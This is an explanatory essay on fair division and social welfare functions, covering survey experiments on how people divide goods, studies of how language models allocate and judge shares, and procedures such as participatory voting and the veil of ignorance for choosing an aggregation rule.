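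Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados provides them with 1,200 and 600 milligrams respectively. This division has the largest sum and, measured from zero, the largest product. Maximin requires giving Smith four of the grapefruit as well, so that each gets 800 milligrams. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose 800 milligrams each and 2% chose the division with the largest sum and product. Among the five divisions offered, the one with 800 milligrams each has the highest power mean only if p is below about −6.8.

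Yaari and Bar-Hillel then tested versions in which Smith absorbed less of the vitamin. In other versions, the numbers represented tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit, and Smith would pay up to $0.50 or $0.20 a pound for either fruit, depending on the version.

| What the numbers measure | Jones, Smith | Maximin's division | Division with the largest sum and product | Half of each fruit | Other |
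|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 100, 50 | 82% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Vitamins | 100, 20 | 82% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Vitamins | 100, 9.1 | 38% | 12% | 17% | 33% |
| Willingness to pay | 100, 50 | 28% | 35% | 9% | 28% |
| Willingness to pay | 100, 20 | 6% | 47% | 12% | 35% |

The first and fourth rows use identical numbers, so any rule that looks only at those numbers must divide the fruit in the same way, but the respondents divided it differently. They probably thought that Smith's poor metabolism gave him a claim to help, whereas a weaker liking for fruit did not. In the third row, Jones has to give up ten of the 12 grapefruit to equalise the vitamins, and most respondents thought that was too much, even to meet a medical need. *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, a survey with similar fruit problems, reports that it was very hard to state a specific general rule without making ad hoc exceptions.

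In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and colleagues asked small groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before members learned their own places in the distribution. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and very few chose maximin. A preference for a guaranteed minimum would also explain why people preferred (51, 51, 51) to (101, 101, 1) in the health survey. But it doesn't explain the vitamin result, because any minimum up to 600 milligrams would have allowed the division that only 2% chose.

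*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) found that three motives together explained most choices: raising the total, helping the worst-off and self-interest. The first two resemble the mix of average and minimum described earlier. Two leading theories based on dislike of inequality did not account for important patterns in the choices.

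Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that the participants were students of economics and business, who learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found a much weaker preference for efficiency among people from other fields. But training doesn't always matter this much. Yaari and Bar-Hillel put their first vitamin question to professional economists and graduate students of economics in the United States and Israel, and got almost the same answers as before.

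The question also affects the answer. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 150 people who judged their own share of ten items divided between four people. When asked whether their share was acceptable, they said yes 73% of the time, but when they could swap it for someone else's, they kept it only 31% of the time. The two questions measure different things, because someone can consider a share good enough and still want a better one.

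A similar difference may explain a conflict over the Nash rule. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024) proposes that people making moral judgments approximate what everyone would agree to, and Moore and colleagues see their survey as support for this theory. Malter and Metcalfe's *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* instead asked participants directly whether two outcomes that rational bargainers might reach were moral. Over 80% judged one outcome immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer for the other. People can therefore consider an outcome a sensible bargain without thinking it is right.

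### Language models as allocators

Moore and colleagues also put their questions to language models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the option with the largest product in 60 to 67 of 72 answers, depending on the condition, and never chose the one with the largest sum. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, gave similar results. When one option had both the largest sum and the largest product, GPT-4 picked it in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers, although it could identify the largest sum or product when asked.

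Without charts, the rates for GPT-4 and people were almost the same, at 40% and 42%. The gap that Moore and colleagues treat as a difference between GPT-4 and people appeared mainly in the area-chart and two-chart conditions, where people saw pictures and GPT-4 read descriptions of the calculations.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 divide goods themselves. They used ten problems from a questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe (2007), and ran each model 100 times on each problem. In one problem, three people value three objects as follows, and there are also 5 units of money to share:

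| Person | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Bob | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Carl | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ann gets object 1, Bob gets object 2 and the money, and Carl gets object 3, each has a utility of 45. This outcome has both the largest minimum utility and the largest product of utilities. Carl still envies Ann, because he values her object at 50. Giving the money to Carl instead removes his envy but leaves Ann with 45, Bob with 40 and Carl with 50. The largest sum of utilities, 140, requires giving Carl two objects and Ann none.

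Among people, 55% chose the equal outcome and 13% chose the efficient, envy-free outcome. GPT-4o proposed the equal outcome in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. In another problem, 33% of people chose a division whose only advantage was equality. GPT-4o proposed that division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

These results seem to reflect how the models searched for an answer more than what they valued. The models' explanations show that they often handed out objects one at a time, giving each to whoever valued it most, a method that rarely produces equal utilities. When Hosseini and Khanna gave them a short list of possible divisions instead, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini and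 Llama almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the largest total utility.

Instructions had less effect than giving the models a list of divisions to choose from. When told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced an equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse. Changing the prompt template or the order of the people and goods also changed the answers. A developer who wants equal utilities should therefore use ordinary software to compute the candidate divisions rather than rely on the model to find them.

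### A leaderboard for sharing out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in a longer task. In each of 63 cases, a model assigned 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models that differed in ability. The study treated assignments as job opportunities, and the number each smaller model received represented its welfare. The score was equality (1 minus the Gini index of the assignments) multiplied by return on investment (the number of correct answers divided by their cost).

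| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Choose among recipients with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest assignments | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, but comparison with the simple strategies in the table casts doubt on this. No model achieved more than 57% of the return of the strategy that favoured the best performers, and random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Most models distributed the work unequally but gained little output by doing so. Some relied too heavily on the ability ratings they saw at the start, and they could see only the three most recent turns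 of the task.

"Utilitarian" is also a loose description here. If a recipient's welfare is the number of assignments it gets, total welfare is the total number of assignments, regardless of who gets them. The benchmark measures a conflict between output and equal opportunity. That conflict is important in practice, but the results don't show which of the three welfare functions a model follows.

The models' behaviour changed easily. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distribution and threatening penalties for inequality each raised equality by 0.08 on average across ten models, and lowered the return by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively. Appeals to fairness as a value raised equality by only 0.02.

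### Newer models as recipients

Han and colleagues tested more recent models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6-Terra, but asked them to judge a share from the recipient's point of view. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions as the 150 people, and gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a much smaller model than GPT-5.6-Terra, had the highest agreement at 67%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

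The models were stricter than people. They nearly always accepted a share if they envied nobody, but often rejected one that met only a weaker standard, such as envy-freeness up to one good. People accepted such shares about half the time, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. When items can't be divided, the Nash rule guarantees envy-freeness only up to one good, so an AI agent negotiating for someone could turn down a Nash allocation that the person would have accepted.

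The models took over 80% of the opportunities to swap shares in a way that benefited both sides, while people took fewer than half. Many people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

Wording affected the models in different ways. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 30% of shares when asked whether they were acceptable and kept 26% when offered a swap, so it changed much less than people did. DeepSeek-R1 moved in the opposite direction from people, rising from 25% to 46%. Fine-tuning two smaller models on the human answers mostly taught them to copy the most common answer, so their answers lost the disagreement that an aggregation rule is supposed to handle.

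Models can also mix principles within a single answer, reaching a conclusion that matches one rule while giving reasons that belong to another. *Incoherent by Design?*, an August 2026 study of moral consistency, includes a prompt with the argument that rural libraries should be funded because their users would gain more than city users. The model agrees in its reply, but mainly on grounds of equality and social justice.

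### Is popular judgement evidence for a rule?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that a theory of justice must be tested against evidence like any other theory, and that the evidence consists of people's moral judgements. They would count only judgements that disinterested people make after reflection, and they accept that a good theory may eventually override some of these. Philosophers already argue in much the same way when they rely on the reader's intuitions, as Diamond does with his coin example and Harsanyi with his pneumonia patients. A survey covers more people, and researchers can sample its cases at random instead of choosing ones that suit them.

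The main objection is that a popular judgement can be wrong. Answers also shift for morally irrelevant reasons. In the health survey, a chart raised support for the product's choice from 54% to as much as 76%, though it changed nothing for the patients. People may be following a rule of thumb, such as never leaving anyone with almost nothing, that happens to match the product in these cases. Moore and colleagues themselves doubt that participants multiply in their heads.

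But some of these shifts are reasonable. Charts also made people more likely to pick the option that both rules favoured, so they probably helped people understand the question. The difference between needs and tastes is harder to explain as confusion. Critics of welfarism can argue that it shows that the source of a utility matters as well as its size. Welfarists can answer that milligrams of a vitamin measure welfare better than willingness to pay does, so the two problems never had the same utilities.

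Popular judgement is more useful for challenging a rule than for establishing one. When only 2% of people accept a division that both the sum and the Nash rule recommend, defenders of those rules need to explain why. But a majority preference for (51, 51, 51) is consistent with dozens of rules. The models' answers add little independent evidence, because models learn from human writing and their choices can depend on whether they construct a division or pick one from a list.

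## Who should choose the rule, and by what procedure

Surveys can show which rule most people prefer, but not whether that preference should decide the matter. In *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum pointed out that a developer who defers to public opinion still has to decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), expected moral disagreement to last. He suggested looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use methods from the theory of voting and collective choice.

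### Who has a claim to choose

Developers have a practical claim to choose the rule, because they know what the system can do, they can correct mistakes quickly, and the system won't run until somebody picks an objective. But they often have a commercial interest in the result, and nobody elected them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, object to developers building in their own moral beliefs when a technology affects other people's lives so much. Openness helps a little. In the health-call system that Verma and colleagues built, the designer picks the welfare function, but the system displays the objectives, the selection criterion and how each candidate scored, so outsiders can criticise the choice even though they have no part in making it.

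Experts can work out what each rule implies, which most people have no time to do. But when experts choose the rule, a moral choice can be mistaken for a technical one. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, gives the example of the discount rate in climate economics, which sets how much future damage counts today. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as $37 at a rate of 1% a year, but only 12 cents at 7%. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a low rate and called for fast, deep cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended moderate, slower cuts. Choosing the rate is partly a moral judgment about how much we owe to future generations, yet the researchers made that choice themselves.

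The case for letting the people affected by a system choose its rule is that they have to live with the results, often know things about their own needs that nobody else does, and can refuse to cooperate. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) recounts how Boston commissioned software to set school start times and reduce racial disparities, then never adopted it because the plan ignored constraints that mattered to the community. But only some of the affected people ever take part, and a majority of those who do may choose a rule that seriously harms a minority.

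Legislatures and regulators can bind unwilling developers. They answer to voters, and they can protect people who never use a system but suffer its effects, such as the residents of a crowded tourist town. However, they act slowly, and their authority is limited to their own jurisdiction, whereas one language model may serve users in a hundred countries. A new government can also reverse what the last one decided.

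The legislature seems to have the strongest claim to choose the rule for a system that people cannot avoid, such as organ allocation, because those affected cannot protect themselves by leaving. A developer has more freedom to choose the rule for a film recommender.

### Weights that governments have used

Governments already weigh some people's gains more heavily than others'. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis adds up what each person would pay for a policy. As Manski notes, this favours the rich, who can pay more for the same benefit, and it can support moving police from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones. Its defenders reply that the winners could compensate the losers, but the analysis doesn't require them to.

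Distributional weights are one remedy. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, multiplies a person's gain by

(median income / person's income)^1.3

Circular A-4, which tells US federal agencies how to analyse regulations, allowed similar weights in its November 2023 revision, with an exponent of 1.4. Suppose a police patrol could go to an area where people earn half the median income or to one where they earn twice the median. Residents of the poorer area would pay $100 for the patrol, and those of the richer area $300.

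| Method | Poorer area | Richer area | Patrol goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $100 | **$300** | richer area |
| Green Book, 2022 | **$246** | $122 | poorer area |
| Circular A-4, 2023 | **$264** | $114 | poorer area |

The exponent is meant to estimate how quickly an extra pound or dollar loses value to people as their income rises. On that reading, both governments were adding up utilities. But a power mean of incomes with p = −0.3 or −0.4, which is slightly more egalitarian than multiplying incomes, gives the same weights. An official who calls 1.3 a measurement therefore doesn't have to defend it as a moral choice, even though it has the same effect as one.

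The American weights did not last. The White House budget office published a draft of the circular in April 2023, took public comments and issued the final version that November. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses but sets no such weights. Elected governments are entitled to make such changes, but a developer that had borrowed the circular's weights would still have had to decide whether to change its own.

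These precedents also depend on income, which officials can use to compare people on a common scale. A model that answers questions about grief or homework has no equivalent figure for each user.

### Stakeholders who build models and vote

Lee and colleagues spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and asks volunteers to drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, often choosing whichever was convenient, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives, so the charity had to balance need against distance.

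The procedure that Lee and colleagues designed has four steps:

1. Each participant compares pairs of possible recipients that differ in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. An algorithm fits a model to the answers.
2. Participants can also write their own scoring rule. They then choose whichever model represents them better.
3. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings.
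4. A member of staff sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group ranked them, and makes the final decision.

Of 23 participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions. All but one thought some groups should have more voting power than others. The researchers averaged the participants' proposals for dividing that power and split each group's share equally among its members' models.

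| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Food donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One staff member had about five times the influence of one recipient organisation. Participants justified this by saying that staff knew the whole operation. Even the donors ranked themselves last or tied for last.

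Lee and colleagues then ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index of donations per recipient fell from 0.68 under the staff's decisions to 0.42. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Serving poorer areas did not require longer trips in this simulation, so the feared conflict between need and efficiency mostly came from poor matching by hand.

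The comparison doesn't isolate what participation contributed, because a formula that the researchers wrote alone, using the same features, might have done as well as the voted one. Choosing recipients at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 0.32, though it didn't favour poorer areas. The interviews are better evidence for participation. People said that being consulted made the algorithm seem fairer, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

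Participants also had limited control over the rule. The researchers chose Borda, explained it and asked for reactions, and three people said they found it hard to think of an alternative. How the researchers asked for people's views also mattered. One staff member gave priority to income and poverty when she wrote a scoring rule, but to travel time when she compared particular cases. She chose the model based on those comparisons because it was closer to how she worked.

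The people who ate the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. That was a reasonable way to start, but the group with the most at stake was represented only indirectly. Nearly all the participants were also white.

US officials recently adopted a points system for allocating donated lungs and are considering one for hearts. To set the weights, they ask people which patient attributes should count. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, and their 2026 heart study instead asked participants to vote on the results of a whole policy, such as deaths on the waiting list. This seems a better question for a welfare function, because few people can foresee what a points formula will do to thousands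 of patients. But the answers were only moderately predictable. The fitted weights matched 76% of participants' answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding those they called too close to decide. People who gave up partway, after about eight questions on average, had no influence on the result.

### People's own views about society

Manski thinks economists have taken people's preferences seriously only when working out each person's utility. They then choose for themselves how to combine the utilities, usually by adding them. But people also care how a society shares things out and whether it treats like cases alike, and some have views about how it should combine preferences. Manski argues that researchers should learn those views and build the welfare function from them.

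Manski's proposal would give the people governed by the rule a say in it, but it would also count preferences that many would want to exclude. He acknowledges that some people favour more inequality or discrimination against particular groups. Harsanyi, who also started from people's preferences, excluded those based on malice, envy or resentment. If a designer does the same, somebody has to decide which preferences to exclude.

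Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, turn part of this idea into a formula. Each person reports how much they value the items on offer and two further numbers, α for how much they mind being behind others and β for how much they mind being ahead. The value of an outcome to person i is then

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (how far others are ahead) − βᵢ × (how far i is ahead)

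with both gaps averaged over everyone else. The designer chooses the outcome with the largest sum of these values.

Suppose one option gives Ann 10 and Bob 2, and another gives Ann 6 and Bob 5. The first has the higher ordinary sum, 12 against 11. If both people report α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the first option is worth 9.2 to Ann and 0.4 to Bob, a total of 9.6. The second is worth 5.9 to Ann and 4.8 to Bob, a total of 10.7, so the designer now chooses it.

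Shirali and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in the ordinary sum is at most proportional to people's aversion to inequality, however many people there are. But one person can still lose a great deal. In an example with ten people and ten items, the first person values every item at 1, and each of the others values a different item at 0.99 and the rest at 0. The ordinary sum is largest when the first person gets everything. With the same α and β as before, each of the others gets the item they want. The total falls by less than 1%, from 10 to 9.91, but the first person's utility falls from 10 to 1. With n people, the person who loses most can end up with close to 1/n of what they had.

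These results are theoretical, and the study did not survey anyone. The method also gives people less control than it seems to, because even two people who both wanted maximin could not get exactly that. With two people, the designer maximises the sum of their utilities minus a fixed multiple of the gap between them. If that multiple were 1, the rule would be the same as maximin, because the sum minus the gap is twice the lower utility. But Shirali and colleagues assume that α and β are below ½, which keeps the multiple below 1.

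People also have a reason to exaggerate. In the example, the choice switches to the second option once Ann's β and Bob's α add up to more than about 0.14. If Ann reports a β of 0.1 and Bob's true α is 0.02, he can raise his utility from 2 to 5 by reporting 0.05.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

A developer could infer a rule from decision-makers' past choices instead of asking anyone about rules. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses as its motivating example the American health officials who closed schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. If those officials were maximising some welfare function, it should be possible to work out which one from their decisions.

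The three options from the first section show how this works. If all three parties count equally, an official who chooses B (9, 5, 3) over A (10, 10, 1) must have a p below about 0.22. If the official also chooses B over C (4, 4, 4), p must be above about −3.1. Each further decision can narrow the range.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that this needs little data when the parties' weights are known. The number of comparisons required grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so their bound for a million people is about four times that for 16. If the weights are also unknown, the requirement grows slightly faster than the number of people. If a share ρ of the recorded decisions are wrong, the requirement is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

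They tested the algorithm with the utility functions of 18 participants in the food-donation project. They chose a value of p and a set of weights, generated noisy judgements from them and checked whether the algorithm could recover both. It did better with more data and less noise. Recovering p was harder when it was negative, because changing a negative p alters fewer predictions. The tests show that the method can find a rule that is known to exist, but not that any real official follows a power mean.

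The method also needs the right utilities, including their zero point. If an analyst records all the utilities in A and B as 10 too high, the choice of B over A implies a p below about −1.85 instead of 0.22, which makes the official look far more egalitarian.

More fundamentally, past decisions may not deserve to be copied. The charity's staff sent most of the food to a fifth of the organisations, partly because they tended to remember the ones they had used recently. An algorithm trained on their choices could encode this habit as if it were a moral view and give the other organisations a low weight. Learned rules are more useful for auditing. An agency that believes it gives priority to the worst-off could check whether the p implied by its record is even roughly consistent with that priority.

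### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Gabriel suggested adapting Rawls's veil of ignorance to AI, and Weidinger and colleagues tested the idea in five online experiments with 2,508 recruits. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different density. The other three members were really computer programs. An AI assistant could either help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Some participants chose between these principles before learning which field they had, and others afterwards.

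The odds ratios below show how much choosing behind the veil raised the odds of picking the principle that helps the worst-off. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a 50% chance to 72%.

| Experiment | Recruits | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Participants told the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
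| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | no significant effect |

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again, this time knowing their position. In the larger repeat, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. People who had chosen the largest harvest were no more likely to keep their choice if they had used the veil (29% with it, 33% without). The veil's effect on the first group is an advantage for a procedure that has to produce a lasting rule, because people are less likely to reject the rule once they learn that another would benefit them more.

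Participants had an equal chance of getting each field, so they were closer to Harsanyi's impartial observer than to people behind Rawls's veil, which rules out probabilities. Harsanyi expected people in that position to maximise the average, but most chose to help the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to fairness rather than caution. In the first experiment, mentioning fairness when explaining the choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness. The stakes were also small, with a maximum harvest bonus of £1.50.

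The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to use the procedure. The veil had no clear effect when participants saw charts of the results but no description of the principles, so whoever writes the descriptions may influence the choice.

Offering only two principles also forces people towards one extreme or the other. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments offered four: maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on inequality. Most groups chose the guaranteed minimum. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes one of these experiments, with 34 groups of five students. Participants knew the chance of landing in each of five income classes. Before the group stage, they practised choosing a principle four times and each time received real money according to the class they drew, so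 they had some experience of each principle's consequences, which a one-off survey doesn't give. *NormCoRe* repeats the design with groups of AI agents. Their choices may reveal something about the models, but the agents have no standing to choose a principle for people, because they will never live on the incomes that result.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a guaranteed minimum. Until someone does, their experiments are better evidence for choosing a rule behind the veil of ignorance than for choosing maximin.

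### The regress

All these procedures combine people's views, so they already use a rule. Lee and colleagues averaged participants' proposals for how unequal voting power should be, which gave each participant an equal say. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged weights, and Shirali and colleagues add up values. Manski makes the same point with a theoretical argument that if people disagree about how to combine preferences, a planner needs a second-order welfare function to settle the disagreement, so society's preferences can never determine everything. People could also disagree about that function, and so on without end.

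The three farmers from the irrigation example show why this matters. Their benefits were as follows, with each farmer's best result in bold:

| Rule | First farmer | Second farmer | Third farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | **198** |
| Nash | 22 | **44** | 66 |
| Egalitarian | **36** | 36 | 36 |

Each farmer does best under a different rule. If they vote once for their favourite, the result is a three-way tie. To break it, they need some other way of choosing between the rules, and the winner depends on which one they use:

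| Way of choosing between the rules | Winner |
|---|---|
| Largest sum of benefits | Utilitarian |
| Largest product of benefits | Nash |
| Highest minimum benefit | Egalitarian |
| Majority vote on each pair of rules | Nash |
| Smallest maximum regret | Utilitarian |

A farmer's regret under a rule is how far they fall short of what their favourite rule would give them. Manski suggests minimising the largest regret as an alternative to adding up utilities, because it limits how badly anyone does relative to their own best result. In this case, that means choosing the rule that leaves two farmers with nothing, because their regrets are only 36 and 44, while the third farmer's would be 132 under the Nash rule and 162 under the egalitarian one.

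### Ways to stop the regress

One proposal is to look for a rule that would choose itself. The table shows why this doesn't help much. Adding up benefits selects the utilitarian rule, multiplying them selects the Nash rule, and maximising the minimum selects the egalitarian rule. This is no coincidence. If people judge rules only by their outcomes, any welfare function will prefer the rule that picks the outcome it ranks highest, which is itself. (The Nash rule needs a fixed reference point for this.)

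Self-selection excludes almost no rules when utilities are comparable, but it becomes too strict a test when only rankings are available. The economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous choices, only a dictatorship always selects itself against every possible set of rivals when there are at least three options.

Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proposed a weaker requirement in 2004, that a voting rule should survive a vote held under that same rule. They found that some societies have no such rule, but that stability is always possible if a constitution sets one requirement for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rule. Suppose the farmers start with the utilitarian rule and can change it only by unanimous agreement. The third farmer will always refuse, so the rule is stable even though two farmers get no water.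 If a simple majority can change it, the first two will replace it with the Nash rule, which would then win a majority vote against either of the other rules. A stable rule helps people plan ahead, but it can still be unfair.

The farmers could also begin by excluding any rule they all reject. For example, they would all prefer the Nash division to a rule that shares the water equally but wastes half of it. Nobody can reasonably complain about such an exclusion, so a designer should always make it. But it removes none of the three main rules, because each is some farmer's favourite. The farmers could go further by each striking out the rule they like least. The first two would strike out the utilitarian rule and the third would strike out the egalitarian rule, which leaves the Nash rule. A larger group with more varied interests, however, could strike out every rule.

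Choosing the rule before interests are known is more promising. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) argues that people can agree on a constitution more easily than on particular laws, because they can't foresee which side of future disputes they will be on. Suppose the farmers' yields vary from season to season, so that each is equally likely to have the most productive land. Over many seasons, each farmer averages 66 under the utilitarian rule, 44 under the Nash rule and 36 under the egalitarian rule. If they care only about their averages, all three choose the utilitarian rule. But if a season without water would ruin them, they have good reason to choose the Nash or egalitarian rule.

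This agreement is in everyone's real interest, unlike one made behind an imagined veil. It suits cases like the shared motorway lane, where any driver may have the urgent trip tomorrow, but not groups whose position never changes, such as the speakers of a rare language that a model handles badly. These speakers already know which rules would hurt them, so asking them to choose as if they didn't is only a thought experiment.

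Where positions are fixed, someone with authority has to decide. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin addressed a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to refuse and patients did not agree on a principle for making those decisions. They proposed that such decisions are legitimate if the insurer publishes its reasons, relies on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, lets patients appeal, and revises its policy in light of new arguments, and if an outside body enforces these conditions.

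This doesn't solve the regress, because people can still disagree about who should have the authority and what counts as a relevant reason. But it is the most workable answer for a system that has to start operating before everyone agrees. It also makes mistakes easier to correct, which a single vote on the rule does not. The food charity, for example, would publish the division of votes and the reasons for it, give the pantries' clients a way to object, and set a date to reconsider.

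To appeal effectively, people need to know how the choice of rule affected them. A refused loan applicant learns little from being told that the lender "balances the interests of all groups". The lender could record what the other rules would have decided and tell the applicant if one of them would have approved the loan.
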